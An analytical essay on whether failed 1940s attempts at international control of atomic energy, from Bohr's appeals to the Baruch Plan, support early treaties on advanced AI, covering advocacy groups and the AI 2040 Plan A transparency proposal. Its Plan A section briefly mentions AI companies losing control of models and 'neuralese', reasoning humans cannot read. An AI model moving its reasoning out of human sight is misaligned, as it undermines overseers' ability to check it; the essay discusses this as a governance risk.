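# The missed chance to control nuclear weapons as an argument for early AI treaties

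## The argument and the events it relies on

People who ask whether governments can control a dangerous technology by agreement usually look to nuclear weapons for comparison. Between 1944 and 1952, scientists, officials and, for a time, the American government proposed putting atomic energy under international rules or an international body, a policy then called international control. The proposals led to no agreement, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons.

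Advocates of an early international agreement on advanced AI now cite those years as a warning. Their missed-opportunity argument is that early control of nuclear weapons was achievable, governments missed the chance, and states should therefore reach an agreement on AI before it is too late. They want a preventive treaty, an international agreement that states make before a dangerous technology exists or has spread widely. Many of them are thinking of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

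*Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* (Markey, 2023), an opinion article for Scientific American by a Massachusetts senator, makes nearly the whole argument. Markey writes that American officials ignored J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the bomb, when he called for international regulation, and that the United States started an arms race instead. He argues that AI has now opened a "critical window" like that of the 1940s, and that the country has a duty not to repeat the mistake.

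### From the bomb project to the hydrogen bomb

Most of these dates come from the chronology in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a long study of the period written with AI in mind.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, opens its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Britain takes part as junior partner. |
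| May–August 1944 | The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on control. |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests the first bomb in July and drops two more on Hiroshima (6 August) and Nagasaki (9 August). Japan announces its surrender on 15 August. |
| January 1946 | The United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission to draw up proposals for control. Stalin had agreed to the commission in December. |
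| March 1946 | An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposes an international authority to own or run all dangerous atomic activities. |
| June 1946 | The financier Bernard Baruch presents an American proposal to the commission. This Baruch Plan adds punishment without a veto to the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme. The Soviet Union answers with a plan of its own. |
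| December 1946 | Ten members of the commission vote for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstain, which amounts to a veto. |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, to the surprise of most American planners. |
| 1952 | The United Nations dissolves the commission. In November the United States tests the first hydrogen bomb, the far more powerful weapon that people around 1949 called the superbomb. |
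| 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a hydrogen bomb. |

Neither country slowed its weapons programme while the commission was talking. The number of warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the missed-opportunity argument looks like this:

1. An agreement costs states least before arsenals exist.
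2. Between 1944 and 1952 an agreement on nuclear weapons was obtainable.
3. Governments lost it by choice, and nothing in their situation forced them to.
4. AI now stands where nuclear weapons stood then.
5. States should therefore agree on limits to AI now.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) takes a general version of the idea that early agreement is easier from the technology scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to control early in its life, but nobody yet knows enough about the harm to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is plain, control has become difficult. The atomic bomb was partly an exception, because in 1946 the harm was already plain and only one country had the weapon. That should have been an especially good time for control, which is a large part of the story's appeal.

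Nuclear history also contains evidence against the premise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) points out that the superpowers reached no arms limitation agreements until the 1970s, because the Soviet leadership did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. Ferguson still wants talks with China now, arguing that a country that is behind is vulnerable to pre-emptive action and so has reason to negotiate. But the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it rejected the American plan.

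Advocates also disagree about who was responsible for the missed chance. Markey blames the United States. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to decades of nuclear close calls and attributes its rejection to Soviet scepticism. If Markey is right, a wiser American government could have kept the chance, but if the Soviet refusal was decisive, a wiser American government would have been enough only if Stalin would have accepted some other offer.

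Advocates also disagree about which moment in nuclear history the present resembles. Ferguson compares it with August 1945 to August 1949, when the United States alone had the bomb. The blogger Signore Galilei (2026), in *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, likewise holds that the chance for control ended with the Soviet test of 1949 and that humanity now faces a similar choice over superintelligence. Bohr made his appeals before any bomb existed, and advocates who cite the hydrogen bomb debate are referring to a weapon that nobody had yet invented. Those two episodes are a better match for a preventive treaty. By 1946, by contrast, the United States already had a small arsenal and had used the bomb twice, so an agreement meant asking it to give something up.

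### Three claims that need different evidence

People who tell this story tend to shift between three claims: that a deal was available, that trying for one was worthwhile even though success was unlikely, and that radical proposals can become official policy.

To show that a deal was available, a historian would have to find terms that Washington and Moscow would both have accepted and then kept. American records can settle only the American side of that question. The Soviet side is harder, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that a shortage of historical work on the Soviet Union limited their work. They judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to bring it about. They also warn against relying on the outcome of a single case, since one large shock might have changed it. The collapse of the talks is therefore weak evidence that a deal was impossible,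 but it hardly suggests that one was close.

Someone can accept all this and still think that trying was worthwhile in expected value. Let *p* be the chance that negotiations produce a treaty that works, *q* the chance of disaster without one, *D* the size of the disaster and *C* the downside of trying. The attempt is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *D* is greater than *C*. When *D* is a nuclear war or the end of humanity, small values of *p* and *q* may be enough. Waslekar reasons roughly this way in *Oppenheimer’s Lesson for the Age of AI* when he writes that even a one per cent chance of civilisational collapse should be enough to act. But his one per cent is only a value for *q*, and the case for a treaty also requires estimates of *p* and *C*.

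The 1940s offer evidence about the harm that negotiating can do. Zaidi and Dafoe list several risks on the American side: talks could weaken whatever diplomatic leverage the bomb provided, reveal how few bombs the country had, and raise public hopes that the government could not meet. Direct bargaining with Moscow in late 1945 did offend Britain and France. For the Soviet Union, the risk was that inspectors might show a future attacker where to strike. Since both countries continued their weapons programmes regardless, talks alone probably did only modest harm to either, but the same would not have been true of a treaty in force.

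The claim that radical proposals can become official policy is by far the easiest of these to support, because it requires only one documented case. In December 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted, with changes, a plan under which the United States would eventually convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Six months later the Baruch Plan was official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe write that two conditions make this more likely: a technology so disruptive that it widens the range of feasible policies, and a sense of crisis in international affairs. The official record alone cannot establish whether the proposals were sincere. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes, as did the Soviet Union.

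Some people who draft AI treaties need no more from precedent than this last claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty with commentary, treats precedent as proof that states can carry out a plan, "not that it will be effective". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, the speaker uses older treaties to answer the charge that regulating AI development is crazy, but tells the audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or easy. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* goes further, taking the 1946 plan as inspiration for a new federal organisation of states and arguing that nothing less would be enough. That argument requires the 1946 plan to have been workable as well as official.

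### How scholars use the comparison

The academic literature on nuclear history and AI is still small. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear case. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, using terms such as "nuclear governance" and "arms control" together with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up their reference lists. The review covered works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

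These rules favour people who found something to learn from the comparison. A scholar who considered it useless and said so in a short piece would probably not be among the 43. The review therefore shows well how people use the analogy, but it is a poor guide to how many experts accept it.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- early development and governance of transformative technologies, where the missed-opportunity argument belongs, along with studies of the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed
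- international security risks and strategy, where researchers adapt ideas such as deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, where much of the discussion concerns an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body set up in 1957 that inspects civilian nuclear activities
- domestic safety regulation, where the models are nuclear plant safety, accident liability and incident reporting

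Hatz finds that the analogy serves three functions across these areas. It gives researchers a developed vocabulary for strategic rivalry. It supplies cautionary lessons, such as the one several authors draw from the Baruch Plan, that a proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rival. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, since anyone who proposes an international monopoly over some part of AI can point out that the American government once proposed one for atomic energy. Hatz's central point is that these uses do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Researchers can also learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI because the technologies differ.

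This is a fair defence of the scholarship, but it supports the missed-opportunity argument less than an advocate might hope. A wider range of policies is consistent with the claim that radical proposals can become official policy, but it has no bearing on whether Stalin would have signed an agreement.

Hatz also observes that earlier studies often took their precedents from the 1940s, while more recent ones frequently turn to the IAEA, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, and the arms control treaties between the superpowers. Hatz connects this change with the speed of AI development and suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can publish. There are exceptions, including a 2024 paper that revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) fits the pattern.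 It assumes that the states signing an AI agreement would rate the danger as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. Part of the support for this assumption is a statement signed by leading AI figures in the United States and China, rather than by governments. If the 1960s are the right comparison, the easier time to act, before arsenals existed, has already passed, and advocates would do better to argue from the treaties that states eventually made.

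### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Unlike the uses that Hatz describes, the premise that AI now stands where nuclear weapons stood does depend on likeness. Five differences count most.

- Private companies develop AI. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022, according to Chesterman. Governments would have to bind firms as well as each other.
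- Software copies easily. A bomb requires particular materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, others can copy them at almost no cost. Advanced chips are a closer parallel to uranium, since they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, but Hatz notes that they are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.
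- AI already has wide economic use. In the 1940s the commercial value of atomic energy was a matter of speculation, and by Ferguson's account the first nuclear power station opened only in 1951. Limits on AI would fall on a working industry.
- There has been no Hiroshima. Everyone who debated control in 1946 knew what the bomb did to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as subtler, more dependent on theory, or fantastic-seeming.
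- AI has no clear plateau in strategic value. A country that can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack gains little from further warheads, which eventually gave both superpowers a place to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI.

Henry A. Kissinger's *The Path to AI Arms Control* grants that such differences matter at least as much as the similarities, but still urges the United States and China to use a "narrow window" while they are the only two AI superpowers. The absence of a plateau can even be a reason for haste, because a rival that expects ever larger gains from continuing will be harder to stop later, though the same expectation also makes it harder to stop today. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that one difference favoured agreement, since the great powers knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin did and their interests clashed less completely.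 Ferguson, writing five years later, calls the relationship between Washington and Beijing a second Cold War.

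## Niels Bohr's appeals for openness

In 1944, about a year before the first test of an atomic bomb, Niels Bohr tried to persuade Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union that their countries were building one.

### The approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr spent the first years of the war in occupied Denmark and doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb before the fighting ended. In the autumn of 1943 he escaped to Sweden and then went to England, where he learned how far work on the bomb had progressed. According to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), he concluded at once that a bomb might be only months away.

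Early in 1944, after some weeks at Los Alamos, Bohr wrote to Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side of the project. He wanted the Soviet Union to hear about the bomb before anyone used it. Otherwise, he feared, the news would destroy what trust the wartime alliance had built and leave no basis for talks on control. Anderson liked the idea but would not back it officially, so Bohr worked through acquaintances. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, took the idea to the president and reported that Roosevelt wanted to discuss it with Churchill.

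Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 went badly. Churchill was busy with the Normandy landings and bickered with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to speak. The president of the Royal Society had warned that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" might let him down. Roosevelt was much more welcoming. Bohr prepared a memorandum for him, dated 3 July, and the two had a long talk on 26 August. According to Aaserud, Roosevelt promised to take the matter up with Churchill.

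On 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note at Hyde Park, New York, that turned Bohr down. They agreed to keep the project in the highest secrecy, to consider using the bomb against Japan, and to have someone make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr should be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr was under suspicion partly because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite him to Russia, although Bohr had written his polite refusal together with the British Secret Service. He was also suspected because he had talked about the bomb to Frankfurter, who had no formal clearance.

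The note rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, writing in The New York Review of Books in December 1964, insisted that Bohr had not proposed this. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to speak privately to Stalin. The public would hear about it only after the governments had reached an understanding, and only if the bomb worked. So the two leaders may have refused something that Bohr never asked for. Alternatively, Roosevelt may have understood Bohr well enough and simply been agreeable when they met in August. Oppenheimer knew that Bohr left that meeting with high hopes, but said in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that Bohr never quoted anything the president had told him.

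A version of the idea came close to becoming policy the next year. In June 1945 a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer, recommended that Washington talk to its allies about the future of atomic energy before firmly deciding to use the bomb. The committee advising the Secretary of War agreed, and expected this to happen at the Potsdam conference in July. At Potsdam President Truman left his interpreter behind, walked over to Stalin and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon. According to Truman, Stalin wished him luck with it. Oppenheimer called this "carrying casualness rather far". The remark was technically disclosure before use, but it came only weeks before Hiroshima, and Truman made no offer alongside it.

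### How openness was supposed to work

Bohr had one argument about when to approach the Soviet Union and another about what kind of world could keep the bomb under control. Both appear in the wartime memoranda that Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, later quoted at length. The argument for an early approach runs roughly like this:

1. The country in the lead tells its allies about the weapon while it is still only a prospect. It need not reveal any technical secrets, because the first talks only have to settle what each government would do if physics that everyone knew in outline led to a bomb.
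2. Each government says what it would concede for the sake of a system of control. Bohr thought that only this exchange could show whether the others were sincere.
3. The leader gives up an advantage that would not have lasted. Bohr expected the explosive materials to become easier to make, until any large industrial country could have the weapon.
4. The other countries gain protection from the bomb and a share in the industrial uses of atomic energy.
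5. If the leader waits until its preparations are far advanced, the same offer will look like coercion, and no great power will accept it.

Bohr's second argument concerned secrecy. Fear of falling behind had already led several countries to explore atomic weapons in secret, and he expected the same fear to start an arms race after the war. In what he called an open world, each state would be able to see the others' laboratories, factories and military preparations, so none would have to arm against a programme it only suspected. His memorandum of March 1945 called for full access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones, rather than relying on goodwill. He thought such control was feasible because producing the explosive materials took a very particular kind of effort.

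Bohr was describing what game theorists call an assurance problem. Both sides would prefer a world without the weapon to a race, but each will arm if it thinks the other is probably arming. Better information can prevent such a race, but not if one side wants the weapon even when it is certain that the other has none. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr knew that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, but hoped that an early and friendly offer, including scientific and industrial cooperation, might change the character of Soviet policy. His case therefore depended on changing both what Stalin knew and what he wanted, and the second was much harder.

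### The open letter of 1950

After the war Bohr kept appealing to statesmen in private. He was unhappy with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because it did not put openness at the centre. In 1948 he asked George Marshall, by then Secretary of State, to have the United States offer to give up secrecy if other countries would do the same. Marshall did not make the offer. Bohr published his open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950, after the UN talks had stalled and the Soviet Union had built its own bomb.

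In 1944 Bohr treated openness as part of an agreement on control. By 1950 his main new point was that no such agreement was possible until somebody took a large first step towards openness. He thought the countries that had pioneered the technology should take that step, since they had the most valuable information to offer. He also argued that the offer was worth making even if the other side turned it down, because a government that refused would be confessing a lack of confidence in its own cause.

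The letter also made public Bohr's approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt. He had published the gist of his views in The Times five days after Hiroshima, but according to Aaserud that article did not reveal the approaches. In the letter he asked individuals as well as governments to demand an open world. But he would not join the other campaigns of the time. He objected to the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, which called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and did not sign the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. Aaserud attributes this to Bohr's conviction that any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information.

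Bohr admitted that openness would require bigger changes from countries building new social systems in "temporary seclusion", which must have meant the Soviet Union and its allies. He asked other nations to help them with this difficulty. But Stalin's government used secrecy to rule as well as to protect itself militarily, so equal openness would have required it to give up far more than the other side. The letter did not appear in Russian until 1985, as Suvorov (1985) noted in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

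### Whether history proved Bohr right

On 19 November 2025 Christina Egelund, the Danish minister for higher education and science, opened a conference in Copenhagen to mark the letter's 75th anniversary. She told the audience that Bohr's thoughts were just as relevant to artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and space (Egelund, *History proved him right*, 2025). The programme also covered AI and the legitimate limits of openness (University of Copenhagen, *Open World Conference 2025*, 2025).

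Egelund proposed a milder openness than Bohr did. The minister defended research security as essential and spoke of opening doors wisely to "trusted partners", while Bohr was writing about a country that Churchill and Roosevelt did not trust. Openness among friends may be good for science, but it does not ease the fear that a rival is secretly arming.

The title of the speech also overstates the case. Nobody made Bohr's offer to Stalin, so he neither accepted nor refused it. Oppenheimer thought that acting on Bohr's advice would at least have rid Americans of some delusions about secrecy, but he said he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope". Some indirect evidence supports his doubt. When Secretary of State James Byrnes went to Moscow in December 1945 to propose a United Nations commission, he worried that his hosts would press him for the secret of the bomb.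 In fact they showed far less interest in the subject than he did. By then, however, the United States had destroyed two cities, and Bohr had warned that a late approach would go badly. The Russians' lack of interest is consistent with his warning, but equally consistent with the view that nobody could ever have persuaded Stalin.

The history of secrecy supports Bohr's side more firmly. Telling Stalin in 1944 would have given away little, since Soviet spies had already informed him of the project. Oppenheimer remarked that the policy of highest secrecy "was not working too well". It did, however, exclude people in Washington and London who might have improved the decision. After the Hyde Park note, Bohr lost his access to Roosevelt, and he never managed to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Few people knew enough to tell Roosevelt and Churchill that they had misread Bohr. Zaidi and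 Dafoe conclude more broadly that secrecy in these years damaged both deliberation and trust. Western records are enough to support that conclusion, which makes it a better lesson to take from Bohr than any claim about what Stalin would have done.

The Soviet Union partly tried something like Bohr's open world forty years later. The University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025) includes a talk by the physicist Frank von Hippel on Evgeny Velikhov, who advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear arms control. Between 1986 and 1989 Velikhov helped to open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny, including monitoring inside the country, and von Hippel credits this with helping to end the nuclear arms race. So a secretive state can open up and reassure its rivals by doing so. But Gorbachev was already looking for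 a way out of the race, while Bohr would have had to persuade Stalin to want one.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for openness about AI is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote the scenario as a recommendation and do not expect events to go that way.

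The deal proposed in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* includes "total research transparency". Companies would do all their training runs and experiments in special data centres that log the work. Anyone could ask to see the code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could also buy computing time there and run experiments with the same access as the companies' own researchers. The models' weights and some of the training data would stay secret. To make the weights hard to steal, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte of research data per second, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. Ordinary customers' conversations with chatbots could remain private.

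The transparency plan does not mention Bohr. In an interview about the scenario (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo cited as his precedent the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs were in constant contact even while the Soviets spied on the bomb project. Bohr had hoped to continue that alliance after the war.

The resemblance to Bohr is still close. He wanted scientific knowledge to be open and the dangerous materials to be under control, and *Plan A* would publish the algorithms while controlling the chips and the weights. Both proposals also call for the leading country to move first. But their reasons for openness differ. *Plan A* argues for publication mainly because outside experts could then check the companies' safety claims, which should lead to better regulation, and secondarily because it would make it harder for companies and governments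 to abuse their power. Every version of the deal must at least reassure the rival, including the versions that keep research secret.

### Openness about scale and openness about methods

A government can therefore reassure a rival without publishing its methods. It can reveal that a project exists, where the computers are and how much work they are doing, without explaining how its models are built. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes this part of the scenario, which uses very nearly the same mechanism as Bohr's but applies it to chips instead of uranium. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides audit. By the scenario's estimate, inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a secret project using the remainder would need more than a decade to achieve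 a runaway advance.

How much a rival would learn about methods depends on the version of the deal. The transparency plan compares four versions and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three of them.

| Version | Who can check how the computers are used | Who can see the methods | Share of algorithmic progress expected to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Both governments and the public | Everyone | About 67% |
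| Filtered transparency | Both governments' auditors, who publish redacted reports | Researchers and auditors inside a security boundary | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Auditors who live on site | People who may not leave or send information out | About 14% |
| No large-scale AI research | Both governments, through declarations and inspections | Nobody, since there is no such research | No estimate |

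If these guesses are even roughly right, total transparency gives away less than it seems to. Nearly half of the progress would get out under filtered transparency anyway, because researchers can remember algorithms when they leave work.

But publishing methods is riskier for AI than it was for atomic physics. A country that knew how to make a bomb in 1945 still had to build enormous plants to produce the explosive, so Bohr could propose opening up the science and relying on control of materials. Anyone who has chips and an existing model can try out a new algorithm straight away. One reader who replied to the announcement of *AI 2040* objected that published techniques might raise models whose weights are already public to dangerous levels. Another pointed out that nobody can take the information back if the policy turns out to be a mistake. Publishing methods also makes a treaty harder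 to verify. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a deal of this kind becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, and every published gain in efficiency brings that moment closer. *AI 2040* mainly responds by proposing to limit the discovery of new algorithms, so the safety of openness about methods depends on how well those limits work.

The best argument for taking the risk is that publication weakens the motive to race. A company has little reason to look for a dangerous new technique if its competitors will see the result at once. The paper's example is "neuralese", a form of AI reasoning that humans cannot read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but each company has an incentive to explore neuralese in case a competitor does. The reader who worried about public weights thought the paper overstated this effect, since being first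 with a technique has some value even when everyone can copy it.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluator METR, describes the present arrangements. METR had just spent months on a report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. Its staff had to justify in advance each piece of information they wanted to publish, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. The author would welcome total transparency but does not expect it, because the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The author thinks outside auditors with wide access are more likely.

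In the case of AI, Bohr's argument supports disclosing the scale of the work more strongly than it supports the other kind of openness. Disclosing scale addresses the fear he was concerned with and gives away much less to a rival. His first step has no real counterpart today, since the Chinese government already knows that American companies are building advanced AI. But it cannot easily see how much computing power they are using inside their data centres, or for what.

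Even with complete openness, the two governments would have to decide how to respond to what they saw. *Plan A* imagines a Chinese company in 2031 making progress on continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from fairly little data. Companies and nonprofits worldwide notice at once, and a frantic argument begins over whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute short of destruction. Bohr's proposal had a similar gap. He suggested a standing committee of experts to recommend changes to the controls as the science advanced, but he did not explain what would happen if a great power rejected its advice, or why a government would admit inspectors who might also show an enemy where to strike.

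## The Baruch Plan in campaigns for an AI treaty

Like Bohr, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report left open what should happen to a great power that broke the rules. Bernard Baruch's plan answered that question, but the plan failed. A campaign for an AI treaty is nevertheless named after it, and other advocates use the plan in quite different ways.

### The terms of 1946

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee behind the report, but David Lilienthal's board of consultants, which included Oppenheimer as its physicist, drafted it. The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium and thorium mines, control the plants that could produce bomb material, license peaceful uses of atomic energy, and inspect countries for secret weapons work.

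Cheating would be easier to spot if only the international authority could mine uranium, because any other mine would be a violation. If countries could mine it for power stations, inspectors would have to find out where every tonne went. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes a plan that relied less on inspection than on an organisation of scientists and administrators that would own the dangerous facilities. The drafters also wanted the authority to be at the forefront of nuclear research. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that they thought a body which only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats. Bohr had wanted openness as the first step, but under the plan, secrets about atomic energy would disappear only once it was in full operation.

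The report left out penalties so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Truman asked Baruch to lead the negotiations on 17 March, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to the Secretary of State. Baruch, who was 75, would have preferred to write his own plan, but he eventually accepted most of the report. He added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations and specified that no member of the UN Security Council could veto it. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the control system was in place.

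When Soviet diplomats accepted the UN commission in December 1945, they insisted that it answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto, in matters affecting security. Most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. So Baruch was asking Moscow to give up a protection it had secured only six months earlier.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a convention banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. Countries would consider how to enforce it only after it had taken effect. He also rejected any weakening of the veto.

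| Proposal | Who would control dangerous activities | When the United States would give up its bombs | What would happen to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | An international authority that owns the mines and controls the plants | After controls are working | Left open |
| Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Largely the same authority | After controls are working | Certain punishment, with no veto |
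| Gromyko's proposal, 19 June 1946 | Each country, under a ban on the weapons | Before controls exist | To be settled later, with the veto intact |

American officials could not accept a ban without verification, since other countries might build bombs in secret. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. When the commission voted on 31 December, the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that Baruch's plan did not prohibit the bomb. Diplomats continued a token debate into 1948, but according to the Department of Energy, the plan was dead by early 1947.

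### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and former technology executive, convened the coalition in July 2024 and launched it on 18 December. It has more than 40 advisers and ten member organisations, including the protest group PauseAI and a working group of the World Federalist Movement.

The idea came slightly before the organisation. In June 2024 Guerreschi (2024), in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, blamed the failure of 1946 on the need to satisfy all five countries with a veto. The essay proposed writing an AI treaty in the way that American states wrote their constitution in 1787:

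1. As few as seven varied countries agree on the mandate of an assembly and the rules for electing it.
2. Other countries join. China and the United States may only come in together.
3. The assembly decides by majority, with more votes for rich, populous and powerful countries. This weighting shrinks as poorer countries gain literacy and internet access.
4. Countries that join early get economic benefits, including a stake in a shared AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion.
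5. The great powers' approval comes at the end of the process, so none of them can stop it at the start.

The vote of December 1946 is hard to reconcile with this diagnosis. Ten of the commission's twelve members supported the Baruch Plan, including four of the five countries with a veto. A majority-rule assembly would have adopted it easily, but the Soviet Union would still have gone on building its bomb. As a model, the American constitution of 1787 has the same limitation, because it took effect only among the states that ratified it.

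Guerreschi's other precedent is the International Criminal Court, which a coalition of campaign groups and small countries such as Trinidad and Tobago helped create. More than 120 countries have joined the court, but the United States, China and Russia have not. An AI treaty could hardly work without the United States and China.

*Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, from January 2025, still favoured the assembly. Guerreschi argued there that even in the best case, the world could not rely on Washington and Beijing to write the treaty. Outsiders could not judge their progress until they published a text, and other countries would refuse to obey strict bans they had not helped to write.

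About a year later Guerreschi appealed for funds on the Effective Altruism Forum with nearly the opposite strategy. He argued that a perfect treaty signed by 100 countries would not matter without the United States and China. Xi Jinping was unlikely to join a treaty led by others, he wrote, and Trump certainly would not, so everything was "in the hands of two men". The coalition is now trying to reach about a dozen people who could persuade Trump to lead a treaty with Xi, which it calls the Deal of the Century. Its strategic memo, more than 350 pages long, profiles possible allies such as JD Vance, Sam Altman, Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV using 517 articles and videos. Guerreschi concludes that most of them are privately uncomfortable with an unrestrained race to superintelligence. The coalition made its first "persuasion tour" of the United States in October 2025.

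The change of strategy makes sense if only two countries can build the most dangerous systems. But with it the coalition gives up its main explanation of how it would avoid the original Baruch Plan's failure, because two leaders bargaining at a summit can each veto the result.

The 1946 plan has also become part of the pitch to Trump. Guerreschi points out that Trump was born on 14 June 1946, the day of Baruch's speech, and says that he could finish what Truman started. Truman's example should worry such a campaign. Most of what the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed became American policy within three months, but Truman then left the terms to Baruch, who added the punishment clause that the report had avoided. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian quoted by Summerscales, says that Truman "wasn't really on board" with giving up the stockpile and sharing secrets with the Soviet Union. Guerreschi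 wants a treaty that prevents superintelligence and serious misuse and reduces global concentrations of power, and he recognises that a bad treaty could lead to authoritarian rule, but a small campaign that persuades a president to negotiate will have little influence over what he signs.

The coalition draws on all three of the claims that people make about the 1940s. To get a hearing, it only has to show that a radical proposal can become official policy, as the Baruch Plan did. To raise money, it has to persuade donors that trying is worthwhile. It had received $60,000 when Guerreschi wrote the appeal and was asking for between $150,000 and $400,000, little enough that a donor who thinks success very unlikely might still give. Guerreschi adds that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, has called the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore", but makes clear that Bengio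 is not a member. The coalition's promise to succeed where the 1946 effort failed depends on much larger assumptions, that a deal was available and that a better procedure would have produced it.

### ControlAI and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks

The essay that ControlAI published in August 2024 pairs the Baruch Plan with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), a later and partly successful negotiation. In these talks, which began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance using what the agreements called national technical means, chiefly satellites, which reduced the need for inspectors on the ground.

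ControlAI concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity, and from SALT that limited measures can build trust between enemies. It therefore suggests starting with shared technical standards, shared code repositories or outside audits of AI systems. An international organisation would also pay for beneficial uses of AI, to give every member a stake in the arrangement. Countries could later move on to a more ambitious agreement.

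Only the essay's contrast between the plan and the later close calls assumes that a deal was available in 1946. These recommendations assume only that governments once considered an ambitious plan and that a more modest one later worked.

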